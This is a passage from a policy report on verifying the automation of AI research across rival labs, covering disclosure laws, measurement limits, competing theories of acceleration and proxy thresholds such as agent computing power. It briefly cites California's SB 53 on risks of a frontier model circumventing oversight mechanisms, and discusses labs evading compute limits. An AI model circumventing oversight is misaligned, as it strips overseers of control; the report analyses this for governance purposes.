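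A public series of measurements that began before any large acceleration would give rivals a baseline, and a company that suddenly stopped publishing would attract attention. Someone would first have to decide what to count. OpenAI finds that data on code output are easy to gather but hard to connect to research progress. It finds other measures, such as how often agents succeed at researchers' tasks, more useful but harder to validate. Its tools change so quickly that its figures cover most, but not all, of its agent use. If a rule left such choices to each company, rivals couldn't compare the resulting numbers.

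### What the law makes companies report

Toner and colleagues examined the transparency rules that existed in January 2026. They found that the European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models and SB 53, a California law on transparency at frontier AI companies, do little to reveal how far companies have automated AI research.

According to Chan and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires each large developer to explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". A company could explain this in full without estimating how much faster AI had made its research. The law also protects some employees who report dangers, which matters for speedup thresholds because most older whistleblower laws center on illegal conduct, and speeding up research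 is legal.

The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of the computing power used to train the models it covers. Total training power is a poor guide to automation because it rises whenever a company builds a larger model. Toner and colleagues also warn that the act may not apply to models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU, which could include the agents that do most of a foreign laboratory's research.

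Governments could ask companies to report more. For the United States, Toner and colleagues suggest two levels of reporting. Companies would give detailed information privately to the government and a general account to the public. They could volunteer the private information through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that already works with them, or the government could compel it under powers such as the Defense Production Act. But some workshop participants who had worked in government valued what companies already told agencies informally. A legal duty to report might put lawyers in charge of those conversations and reduce what officials learn.

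Private reporting has a larger drawback for deterrence, because it informs a company's own government rather than the rival government. If Anthropic told the US government everything about its research pace, the Chinese government would know no more than before. The US government would learn about Chinese laboratories only from what they published, from an agreement with China or from spies. National disclosure laws could help a government manage its own companies and recognize when a rival had reason to be alarmed, but they can't by themselves show either side that the other is holding back.

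### The case that a government could not know

Toner and colleagues concluded that the existing evidence was insufficient to measure, understand or forecast the automation of AI research. They explain that voluntary disclosure stays patchy because companies have little reason to spend money collecting the information, much of it is commercially sensitive, and some of it is useful for attracting investment. They think research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting AI began to operate outside the company.

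The workshop took place in July 2025, and companies have published much more since. Anthropic now rates how much of its research Claude leads, and OpenAI counts agent hours and interventions. These disclosures are still voluntary, and the companies decide what the figures include. Outsiders have learned much more from them about activity inside two American laboratories than about the pace of research.

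Better data might not settle the matter either, because people fit the same observations into different theories. Toner and colleagues describe several:

- In an explosion, AI automates more and more of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next.
- In a fizzle, automation also spreads, but the discoveries it yields are too small to keep the process going.
- Under Amdahl's law, tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress.
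- In an "expanding pie", progress may be rapid, but it keeps creating new tasks that only people can do.

The early signs of an explosion in AI progress could look much like those of a speedup that soon hits a bottleneck. If a rival's agents took over most of its coding, an analyst who expected an explosion would see the start of one, while an analyst who expected Amdahl's law to apply would expect the work that had not been sped up to limit further gains. Toner and colleagues found that both camps could explain away contrary evidence. Government analysts would probably divide in the same way, and a decision on sabotage might then depend on which analysts were consulted.

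Toner and colleagues order research tasks from engineering, through running experiments and producing ideas, to setting strategy. Full automation requires AI that can set strategy, but there may be little data on that ability until shortly before AI has it. They suggest tracking how fast AI advances through the earlier tasks, which gives some warning if progress is steady and much less if it speeds up.

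The strongest reason to doubt that a government could know is that the laboratories can't determine how much AI speeds up their own work. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could give only a wide range. A foreign intelligence service with excellent sources would be unlikely to do better, and would also have to allow for deception. It could learn that a laboratory was alarmed by its own progress, or that its leaders believed they had crossed the threshold. That would be valuable intelligence, but it would be evidence only of what the laboratory believed.

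### Whether a proxy could stand in for a speedup

States might avoid having to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI by defining the red line in terms of something easier to observe. Two candidates are the level of automation, such as the share of research that AI leads, and the amount of computing power that a laboratory gives its agents. Inspectors could check both against records.

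The difficulty is choosing the threshold value. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* raises this problem for automation metrics in general and notes that Anthropic has reported several such metrics without proposing values that would trigger limits.

The pace of research also doesn't rise in proportion to automation. The next table applies Amdahl's law to researchers' work and then uses Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55. It assumes that AI does its share of the work instantly and that computing power stays the same.

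| Share of researchers' work that AI does | Researcher uplift | Research pace |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 1.5x |
| 90% | 10x | 3.5x |
| 95% | 20x | 5.2x |
| 99% | 100x | 12.6x |

In this example, going from 95% to 99% automation adds more to the pace than the first 95 points. Chan and colleagues also warn that removing a final bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. A red line at 50% would forbid a good deal of harmless work, and one at 95% would leave almost no time to respond. The example is extreme, since real agents need time and supervision, which would reduce the speedup from a given level of automation.

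Computing power for agents is easier to measure, but a fixed limit on it would become less restrictive over time. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the efficiency of training algorithms had about tripled every year. If the efficiency of running agents improved as fast, a limit that allowed 10,000 agents one year would allow 30,000 equally capable ones the next. Negotiators would have to lower the limit regularly, against the wishes of whichever side was gaining most.

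Laboratories could also get around it. A company might route its research agents through the service it sells to customers, or have a subsidiary buy the agents. A limit on the ratio of internal to external use would fail even without such evasion, because sales can grow faster than internal use. If the laboratory with 3,000 researchers doubled its agents' computing power while its sales tripled, the agents' share would fall from 2.9% to 2%, even though the amount of automated research had doubled.

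A proxy such as agents' computing power would be a poor measure of a speedup, but it could still work as an agreed limit. If two governments promised to keep that computing power below a certain amount and admitted inspectors, an inspector who found twice that amount would have shown a broken promise, and neither side would have to prove that research had become faster. Some laboratories would break the limit without accelerating, and others might accelerate while staying within it by finding better uses for the computers they were allowed. Because spies can seldom audit a data center, the arrangement would also need the cooperation that deterrence is meant to replace.
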